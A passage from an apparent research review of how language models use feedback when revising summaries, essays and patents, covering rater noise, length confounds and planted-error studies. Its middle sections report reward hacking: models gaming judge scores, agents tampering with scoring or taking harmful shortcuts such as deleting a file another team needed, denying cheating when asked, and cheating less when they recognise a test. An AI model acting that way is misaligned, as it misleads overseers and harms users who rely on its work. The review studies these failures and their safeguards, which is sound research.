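| Longest revision | 65.0% |

The program that had chosen the revisions in 2022 now did no better than chance. It relies on a good revision resembling the comment, which is only likely if the comment describes the text that the person wants. The model's answers did somewhat better, although the result depended on how the researchers worded the question. The five wordings they tried scored between 50.0% and 58.0%, and combining them gave 56.0%. Choosing the longest revision, without using the comment or the post, beat every other method. Its lead was within the margin of error over the trained models and a little more than two standard errors over the combined question. The researchers classed length as a rule specific to this task and used the model's choices in the rest of the study.

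Length may have been a fair guide to quality here. Most complaints were about missing content, and the annotators' own summaries averaged 41 tokens, 12 more than the model's first attempts. The researchers also cut off every text at 48 tokens and deleted the last sentence if it was incomplete, so some of the shorter revisions may have been summaries that had lost their endings. The limit kept the longest revision from being very long. Without it, choosing the longest revision could easily have selected padding.

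Raters may also have simply preferred longer texts. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, part of people's preference for their models' summaries disappeared. The comparison with random choice can't separate the two explanations, because a revision that restores a missing fact is usually longer too.

Length can distort the results of any experiment that uses overall preference to measure feedback use. A comment about an omission makes the revision longer, so raters may prefer it for its length regardless of what it adds. Comparing revisions of similar length would reduce the problem. Asking raters directly whether the revision addressed the comment is less affected by length, but a longer text still has more chances to include the requested fact. Anyone who proposes a model for selecting revisions should first check that it performs better than selecting by word count.

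### Agreement, noise and cost

The annotators were fairly consistent by the standards of the field. When two of them compared the same pair of summaries, they agreed 70% of the time. They agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. These two figures fit together. If each annotator independently matches the researchers' choice with probability 0.81, two annotators will agree with each other whenever both match or both differ:

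0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69

That is very close to the observed 70%, which suggests that the annotators did not share a taste that differed from the researchers'. If they had, they would have agreed with each other more often. But the estimate is rough because it rests on 17 annotators and only 10 posts. It also concerns choices between two summaries, so it provides little evidence about how consistently people judge whether a revision has incorporated a comment.

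Random disagreement among raters shrinks a measured gain, as a judge model's random errors do. Here it multiplies the gain by 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62, so the 4.5 points that feedback added to the win rate might have been about 7 with perfectly consistent raters. The share of the improvement that needed no feedback would still be about two thirds, because the noise shrinks both gains by the same factor.

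The last step of the study, in which the researchers trained models on the revisions, gives a better indication of how much human ratings can vary. Raters preferred summaries from a model trained on 5,000 revisions to the annotators' own summaries 31.3% of the time. For a model trained on the annotators' summaries, the rate was 28.9%. When people ranked the same summaries again in a second evaluation with some different competitors, the rates rose to 36.0% and 35.4%, and the gap shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the different competitors and to ordinary variation between raters. Differences within a single round are more reliable than differences between rounds, because the same raters see the same alternatives. Still, in a human evaluation of this size, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better.

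Win rates against human summaries also depend on who wrote those summaries. The 2022 model, trained on only 100 revisions, won 51.0% of the time against summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred hired annotators' summaries to summaries like these 72.0% of the time, and the later model competed against the hired annotators. Because the later model faced much stronger competition, the 2022 model's higher win rate doesn't show that it was better.

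Neither comparison shows how much the comments contributed to training, because the main comparison did not include a model trained on revisions written without comments. A model trained on the unrevised first summaries won 27.3% of the time, only 4 percentage points less than the one trained on revisions. Revising without a comment also improves a summary, so part of that difference may not come from the feedback.

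Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost 40,000 dollars. On average, an annotator took about one minute to choose between two summaries, three minutes to write a comment and three and a quarter minutes to write an ideal summary. At that pace, the comments on 5,000 posts alone would take around 250 hours. Evaluation costs also rise with each new model tested. These posts were short, with summaries of a sentence or two. A rater checking a revised summary of a clinical trial against the full report would need far longer.

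### Authors revising summaries of papers they know

In all these experiments, the person who judged a revision could be someone other than the person who requested it. A crowd worker then has to guess what the annotator meant by a comment, which is a good reason to ask users about the revisions they requested.

Choi and colleagues ran a user study of summary revision alongside their logic-grid experiments. They recruited 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English and asked them to name papers they knew well. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, summarised part of a paper at the length the participant wanted, and the participant then worked on the summary until satisfied with it. Participants could correct facts, wording or structure, but the researchers advised against sweeping requests, such as asking for everything to be paraphrased. Each session lasted 90 minutes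 and covered up to three papers or sections.

Participants revised every summary in three ways: by sending ordinary messages, by editing the text directly as in the grid experiments, and in a mixed mode where they could use either method for each correction. The order of the modes varied, so that practice and tiredness would not always favour the same one. After each mode, participants gave scores from 1 to 10 for five things:

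- their satisfaction with the final summary
- whether the model took up their feedback
- whether it preserved the parts they were happy with
- whether it also improved parts they had not mentioned
- how tired they were.

The middle three questions are human-judged versions of the cell-level measures from the grids. Direct editing scored higher than messages on all five questions, with the largest gap on fatigue. The mixed mode scored highest of all.

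The interviews help explain the scores. Participants liked messages when they knew what direction they wanted but not the exact words. They complained that the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected, changed parts they had not mentioned and undid edits they had accepted. They also had to reread the whole summary because the model rewrote all of it. Direct editing was quick for a word or phrase but less useful when a participant did not know how to fix the problem. Many ended up using messages to restructure the summary and direct edits to polish it.

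A model that preserves most of a summary can still be very annoying to use, so the complaints about lost content are compatible with the grid experiments, where even small models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one turn to the next. Suppose a user wants to keep 20 details in a summary, and the model preserves each with a probability of 95%. It will lose one detail per revision on average, and only about a third of revisions will keep all 20. The user also has to find out what is missing.

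Self-report is the obvious way to measure fatigue, and probably a good way to measure whether a vague request succeeded. If a doctor asks for more weight on the side effects, the doctor is the best judge of whether the new version has enough. But participants knew which mode they were using, and the effort it took or the sense of control it gave them could have affected their opinion of the summary. As in the grids, some of the acceptance under direct editing is automatic. Preservation scores also depend on what participants noticed, since someone who doesn't check for the sentence about dizziness won't notice if it is gone.

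Users also can't report what the model would have done without their comments. Even when a revision fixes the fault they named, the feedback may not be the reason, because the crowd workers' results on Reddit summaries show that a model can fix nearly a third of such faults unprompted. The requests also differed between modes. People could choose corrections that suited the mode, and by the second or third pass over the same material they already knew what they wanted to change.

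The study covered only 15 participants, one model and one kind of document, and it is better evidence of which way of working people prefer than of how much feedback a model uses. Each participant judged summaries of papers they had picked themselves, so the ratings also don't show whether another expert would have agreed. A useful follow-up study would give each finished summary to a second person who knows the same paper, along with the corrections the first person requested. The second person could check each correction and look for anything that had been lost, without being told how the summary was produced.

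## Experiments in which the judge's score becomes the target

Researchers often add a judge model when they have a model revise a text repeatedly. The judge comments on a draft, the author model revises it, and the judge grades the new version and comments again. The score therefore also influences the writing, and qualities the judge overrates can build up in the text.

### How a score can rise when quality does not

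Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

*Bias* is the amount the judge consistently adds to a score for features that don't improve a text, such as padding, flattery or a confident tone. *Noise* is random variation from one grading to the next. Reward hacking means that optimization raises average bias while average quality stays level or falls.

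Here is how the trial summary might fare over three rounds, with invented numbers:

| Version | Quality | Bias | Noise | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 6.0 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 6.6 |
| Round 1: adds the early stop | 7.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 7.3 |
| Round 2: calls the trial "rigorous" | 7.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Round 3: adds "robust evidence", cuts the dizziness | 6.5 | 2.0 | +0.1 | 8.6 |

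The first revision repairs the omission and deserves its higher score. After that the score climbs another 1.3 points while the summary gets worse.

Bias does much less harm when the judge grades only once, at the end. If it scores every summary half a point too high, the difference between revisions with feedback and the no-feedback control stays the same. A bias that favours one group distorts the result, as when polish made a 30-point effect look like 8, but its size depends on how the texts happen to be written. When the judge's comments guide repeated revisions, each revision can move the text closer to what the judge overrates. The control doesn't correct for this, because the model in the control doesn't receive the comments that show what the judge scores highly.

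Selection can have the same effect without any comments. Suppose a program keeps the best-scoring of 20 drafts. Quality, bias and noise vary independently between drafts, each along a bell curve, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 points. The winner will score about 2.3 points above the average draft, with about 1.5 of those points from bias, 0.4 from quality and 0.4 from noise. If the judge graded the winner again, the gain from noise would disappear but the gain from bias would remain. Training repeats such choices thousands of times and also changes the model, which learns to write what the judge overrates even in its first drafts.

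### Five rounds of editing college essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether a few rounds of revision are enough to cause this without any training. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Both used a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail, and style.

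The researchers also hired 23 annotators who had a humanities degree or taught the humanities. Three of them graded each essay with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two essays from the same chain of revisions. An *offline judge* also scored the essays. This was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores did not influence the revisions.

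When GPT-3.5 both edited and judged the essays, the judge in the loop scored the originals about the same as people did but the edited versions much higher than people did. The human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Grammar and punctuation, the most objective part of the rubric, was the only part where the judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising. On the other three parts, the human scores either stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

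GPT-4's scores diverged less from the human scores. They were still too high, especially for the middle versions, but the human scores rose again towards the end. This is weak evidence that stronger models are safer, because the comparison covers only two models, both from 2023.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the essays drift towards qualities that both overrate. But the offline judge was also the same model, so essays that exploited those blind spots should have received inflated scores from it too. The inflation therefore seems to depend on the conversation. Perhaps the judge raises its score simply because it sees that the changes it asked for were made.

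Another part of the experiment complicates this reading. The researchers let the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between judge and human scores was not statistically significant, even when the judge saw more. But with 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

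The human scores could also have fallen because the author followed its feedback. For example, if the judge recommended more ornate language, the author could have made the essay worse by adding it. The study had no control without feedback and did not try a different model as the judge.

### Judge-guided revision of patents

A more recent study of patent drafting does have a no-feedback control. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turn scientific reports into draft patents. A separately run judge model scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and wrote a report with recommendations. The drafting model then revised the patent, either with this report or with only a request to improve it. These are the judge's average scores for nine inventions, with the revised drafts scored after four rounds:

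| Drafting mode | First draft | Generic revision | Judge-guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-high reasoning | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

In instant mode, the score rose by 1.28 points with the judge's reports and by 0.90 without them, so the feedback accounts for 0.38 points of the gain. With extra-high reasoning, the score rose by 0.92 points with the reports, and the feedback accounts for 0.45 of them. This resembles the result for human preferences on Reddit summaries, where about two thirds of the apparent benefit of feedback did not depend on the feedback.

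Some of those 0.38 points could be bias, because the judge that wrote the reports also graded the revisions. Koike-Akino and colleagues averaged five gradings of every draft, which reduces noise but not bias.

To check the judge, a professional patent attorney scored 22 matched drafts on the same dimensions. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher on average, though drafts that the judge rated highly also tended to do well with the attorney (a correlation of 0.72). Agreement varied greatly by dimension:

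| Dimension | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience in examination by the patent office | 0.04 | +1.58 |

An excess of 1.85 points would cancel out in the comparison with generic revision if it were the same for every draft. The weak correlations are more worrying, because they give little reason to think that a draft whose judge score rises on those dimensions would also get a higher score from the attorney. Some of the correlations may be weak only because the scores varied little across drafts. On claim strength, the judge's and attorney's scores differed by only 0.32 points on average, so each probably gave most drafts similar scores. And with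 a single attorney, we can't tell how well two attorneys would have agreed.

The judge also rated most of the AI systems above a skilled human drafter, particularly on disclosure and figures, the two dimensions where its scores most exceeded the attorney's. The study used the attorney's scores to check the judge, not to compare the two kinds of revision, so it is still unknown whether an expert would prefer the judge-guided drafts.

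### Training against a judge

Training optimizes for a judge's score far more strongly than four or five rounds of revision do. In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, like the checklists researchers use for evaluation. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge model decides which criteria each answer meets, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Companies use this method for open-ended tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice.

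Training on a judge's score can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three much stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training.

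Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions. About 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the right one. If a criterion requires the trial summary to mention the early stop and explain why it matters, a careless judge will pass a summary that only mentions it.

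To find gaps in the criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

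The likely reason is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. The researchers note that this evidence is only correlational. The panel also consists of models, which may have their own biases. Judge models tend to favour longer answers, but this panel preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result.

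A rubric for summaries could easily have the same gap. If the rubric lists facts that the trial summary should mention, training on it would reward a model for including them all but give little reward for keeping the summary short.

### Which flaws a model finds

A judge can have many biases, and a model won't exploit all of them. Wang and colleagues studied this by adding a known bias to a judge. The judge added 0.5 to an answer's score if the answer had a certain feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed layout. This bonus was large, since a score above 0.5 without it counted as a success. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

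The 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight training runs. At the start, the favoured words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them after 68 to 116 steps. Self-praise was more typical of bad answers, and the model took 460 steps to begin exploiting it in one run and 478 in the other. A model seems to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already accompanies good work. In summaries, length is an obvious candidate for such a feature, since longer summaries often cover more.

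Training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 36.1. Training with the ordinary judge raised it to 47.4.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of the flaws that judges already had a model would exploit first. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the judge compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges still accepted nonsense. One of them, a model from 2026, accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 85% of the problems.

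They predict which pattern the model will learn first by multiplying how often the model produces each pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 1% of them have a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, that pattern earns about 2.3 rewards per step. If 4% have one that the judge accepts 60% of the time, it earns about 6.1, so the model should learn this second pattern first, even though the judge is better at catching it. Of 36 training runs with seven judges, 12 led to exploitation, and the prediction was right in all 12. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of them.

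A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation. In three runs on hard problems with each of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate judge every time and the less accurate one only once. The experiment was somewhat artificial, however. The model was very small and almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers had to teach it to produce them before the training began.

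### Fixed tests can be gamed too

Models also cheat on tasks that a program can grade, so using only those tasks does not prevent cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat when they carry out ordinary tasks as agents. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

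Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scoring and harmful shortcuts as cheating. According to Faisal, one agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Other tests had similar results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Negative feedback did little to prevent cheating, since most agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as having failed review copied it anyway. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

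Measuring this kind of cheating often requires a judge model too. AISI uses one to read everything the agents did, and treats its results as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cases. A low rate can also mean that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick and tentative experiments in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour.

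So reward hacking alone is not a good reason to prefer objective tasks. A model's opportunities to cheat depend largely on what it can access. Agents that can edit files and run programs have many ways to cheat, while the solvers in *Feedback Friction* had very few because they could only submit an answer for a program to compare with a key. Cheating on a fixed test is also easier to prove. An altered test file leaves little room for dispute, whereas people may disagree about whether a confident sentence in a summary is padding or good style.

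### Which safeguards hold up

The easiest precaution is to have a judge that hasn't seen the conversation do the final grading. In the essay experiment, this brought the scores back to roughly the human level. But a fresh copy of the same model has the same biases, so it can only remove inflation that comes from the conversation.

A judge from another model family can help show whether a rising score reflects better answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the training judge's score for their largest model rose to 72%, while the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one score fell while the other rose. Late in training, the answers were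 mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Judges from different model families can still favor the same kinds of answers. When Wang and colleagues trained their model to praise itself, it scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, against 33.3 for the model they trained without the added bias. On a general benchmark that uses a different judge model, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that this judge happened to favor the model's habits. Outside judges are also expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks.

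The paper's own remedy, *rubric dropout*, leaves out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. It needs no extra calls to a judge. The table gives the outside judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters). The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
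|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points when none were. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, and so was giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most.

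The best scores hardly differ between the rows, so stopping the ordinary training run at its peak would give most of the benefit. The training judge's score can't be used to find that peak, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria provided, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. For a revision loop, the equivalent is to stop after one or two rounds, since most of what people liked about the edited essays was there after the first.

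Fixing known flaws one at a time looks less promising. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a model had exploited first, the model switched to another only 10 or 20 steps later. Detecting problems early is more useful. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and looks for habits that spread over time. It detected the hacking in all six runs and placed its start within about 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in half of them. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

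Researchers can also test a model against criteria that play no part in the feedback or the training. HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, revealed the weaker judge's flaws in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. For the trial summary, a researcher could keep back a list of facts that the first version got right, including the one about dizziness, and check the final version against it. Such a list can't catch a fault that nobody thought to include, and even a long list can miss a lot, since the panel preferred the untrained model when it compared whole answers without one. A study of summaries therefore needs whole-answer comparisons as well, and people who know the source should make some of them.

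## Planted errors and a control without feedback

Whole-answer comparisons can also give a wrong impression of whether feedback helped. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that answers a model wrote when shown a user's comment scored no better than answers it wrote from scratch, and often much worse. They concluded that such comments are a noisy signal. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the comments are useful and that the grading was flawed. Their main evidence comes from the experiment in which they planted faults in good answers, so they knew exactly what each comment should fix.

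Both groups study comments that people volunteer in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) compared these to the nods and murmurs listeners use to show they have understood. In a negative comment, the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error (with or without correcting it), or asks for clarification. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages.

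### The case that users' comments are noisy

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from each of two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people test chatbots against each other. An automatic detector had flagged each exchange as containing negative user feedback on an answer. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, then wrote two new answers, one using the user's request, the original answer and the feedback, and the other using only the request. A *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored both answers twice, once with the feedback in its input and once without. The table shows how often the answer written using the feedback scored higher.

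| Pair | LMSYS, comment shown | LMSYS, comment hidden | WildChat, comment shown | WildChat, comment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written with the comment, against written from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Written with the comment, against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Written from scratch, against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

Even when the grader knew what the user had complained about, it did not prefer the answers that responded to the complaint. The training results were similar. Liu and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on each kind of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the models trained on feedback-based answers did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, they did worse in all four, by 4 to 20 points. GPT-4 graded both tests, but this result is hard to explain by a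 grader overlooking particular repairs, because the questions were new.

The result has other possible explanations, though. The answer from scratch differs from the usual no-feedback control because the model never saw the original answer. For the feedback-based answer, the model saw the comment but also started from a weak draft, which on LMSYS usually came from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. The draft may have hurt the answer as much as the comment helped. The detector also made many mistakes. In conversations that people had labelled in full, only 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and only 30% of those it flagged as negative feedback were negative feedback. Some of the "comments" were probably new requests, and an answer that incorporates a new request will look odd as a reply to the first one.

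On LMSYS, the same answers won 19% of comparisons when the grader wasn't shown the comment and 48% when it was.

### Errors planted on purpose

With a planted error, there is no doubt that the comment is feedback, and little doubt that it is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used this procedure:

1. They took answers by o3, a strong OpenAI model, to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic.
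2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash spoiled each answer in four ways, with as small a change as possible. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or reversed a piece of logic. This gave 2,000 spoiled answers.
3. The same model wrote three comments on each error, in the style of a slightly lazy user. One explained how to fix the error, one only named the problem, and one only said that the answer was wrong.
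4. A model revised the spoiled answer with a comment and, separately, without one. In the control, the instructions asked it to look for gaps, inaccuracies and problems of tone, but did not reveal that there was an error.
5. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the revisions in two ways. To measure *issue resolution*, it saw the comment that explained the fix and decided whether the revision had carried it out. In the *pairwise comparison*, it saw the conversation and both revisions, but not the comment, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

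In one omission, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. People checked 64 of the spoiled answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised the text. Gemini 3 Flash was repairing errors it had planted itself. The researchers also ran the comparison on 1,000 real comments from a public collection of conversations, with no planted errors.

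### How many faults the comments repaired

Because the raw gain depends so much on what the model would have fixed anyway, a fairer comparison divides it by the faults that were left:

share of remaining faults repaired = (rate with feedback − rate without) ÷ (100% − rate without)

For the large model on planted errors, this is 9.3 ÷ 13.7, or about 68%.

| Faults and model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with it | Gain in points | Share of remaining faults repaired |
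|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 | 68% |
| Planted, small (main text) | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 | 61% |
| Planted, small (appendix) | 49.2% | 80.8% | 31.6 | 62% |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 19 | 63% |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 27 | 36% |

The paper gives two sets of rates for the small model. The appendix figures are probably correct, because they match the average rate across the four kinds of error. With either set, the small model gained more than three times as many points as the large one on planted errors but repaired a slightly smaller share of the remaining errors. On real comments, the small model also gained more points but repaired a much smaller share, so the two measures rank the models differently.

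This calculation assumes that feedback never stops the model from fixing a fault it would have fixed alone. Suppose the model would leave 100 faults unfixed without feedback. If feedback leads it to fix 80 of those but miss 20 others that it would have fixed alone, the net gain is 60, and the formula gives 60% instead of 80%.

The paper's counts allow a check. The large model left 274 of the 2,000 planted errors unfixed in the control, and it fixed 205 of those, or 75%, when it had the comment. Its net gain was about 186, so it must have fixed about 19 other errors only in the control. The same calculation for its 1,000 real comments gives 72%, with about 25 fixed only in the control. The check fails for the small model on planted errors. The paper counts 574 errors fixed only with the comment, but the appendix rates imply a net gain of 632, and the net gain can't exceed that count.

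The higher shares are not necessarily better estimates. A model that revises the same answer twice will sometimes, by luck, fix a fault on one try and miss it on the other. The 75% includes all such lucky repairs as effects of the comment. The subtraction largely cancels them, because a lucky repair is about equally likely in either version, so 68% is the more cautious figure.

Vaguer comments helped less. The middle two rows of this table come from a smaller sample, with 100 requests for each kind of error:

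| What the model learned | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

About a third of each model's gain came from being told that there was an error. Compared with the stricter control, in which the model is told only this, the full comment added about 6 points for the large model and 21 for the small one.

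A third model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, used much less of the feedback than the two main models, which may therefore not be typical. In a first test on about 400 planted errors, it fixed 48.5% without the comment and 54.7% with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe this as the same trend. The direction is the same, but the gain is only 12% of the errors left unfixed without the comment.

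### Choosing between a repaired answer and a broken one

The pairwise comparisons gave different results. On planted errors, the judge preferred the large model's revision made without the comment in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. On real comments, it preferred the revisions made without the comment for both models. The revisions made with the comment won only for the small model on planted errors, by 51.2% to 34.3%.

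These preferences needn't be mistakes, because usually both revisions had fixed the fault and the one without the comment might have been better in other ways. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with the comment had fixed the fault and the other had not:

| Faults and model | Cases | Judge preferred the repaired answer | Judge preferred the unrepaired answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
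| Planted, large | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, small | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, large | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, small | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

For the large model's revisions, the judge did little better than chance on planted errors and much worse on real comments. The revisions were not made to raise the judge's score, so the score inflation that builds up over repeated rounds does not explain this result. Crowd workers judging Reddit summaries had shown a milder form of the same gap, because comments improved the repair of named faults far more than they improved overall preference.

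It is less clear that these mistakes explain the overall preference. If the judge had chosen the repaired answer in every one of these cases and its other verdicts had stayed the same, the large model's revisions with feedback would have gone from losing 33% to 55% on real comments to winning 47% to 42%. The small model's result would have reversed in much the same way. On planted errors, the large model's revisions without the comment would still have been slightly ahead, 34% to 32%. Both revisions had fixed the error in about 85% of those cases, so the judge was mostly comparing other things. An overall comparison can therefore hide the benefit of feedback even when the judge makes no mistakes about the fault.

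### Why the judge overlooks repairs

The judge can recognise these errors when the two texts are otherwise the same. When it compared each original answer with its spoiled copy, it preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the kind of error. The errors are harder to recognise when the judge compares two revisions of the same answer, because the revisions can differ in almost every sentence.

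A judge can miss a minimal change if it is subtle enough. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence, and three people confirmed that the edits had this effect. The researchers then compared seven judge models' verdicts on the original and edited versions. On average, the verdict changed for only 21% of the claims that had lost a hedge such as "may", 30% of those that now covered a wider population, and 38% of those that no longer stated the conditions under which the effect appeared. These edits are harder to notice than a swapped name, and a judge that scores each version by itself can't compare the two. In an earlier test with planted errors, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), one grading method missed 44 of 74 altered numbers.

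One of two explanations Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer for their judge's mistakes is that it rewards style. A model that classified the revisions found more changes to content when the large model had the comment, and a larger proportion of stylistic changes when it didn't. This doesn't show why the judge preferred the revisions it chose, but a further experiment is more persuasive. The researchers had the large model revise its unrepaired revisions again, either with the comment or without. In the 123 cases where only the version with the comment ended up repaired, the judge chose that version just 34% of the time. The judge seems to have rewarded another round of general polish more than the repair, though length may also have played a part.

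Their other explanation is that a model struggles to judge faults it can't fix by itself. To test this, they had the large model judge the small model's revisions, again using only pairs in which the small model had fixed the fault with the comment but not without it. The large model chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without the comment, and 72.2% of the time when it needed the comment.

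That is a real difference, but the model still chose correctly most of the time (72.2%). When it chose between its own revisions of faults that it could not fix unaided, it was correct only 54.4% of the time. It could not fix the faults unaided in either case, so something about its own writing must have made the choice harder. The polish of that writing is a plausible explanation, though the two sets of faults are not identical.

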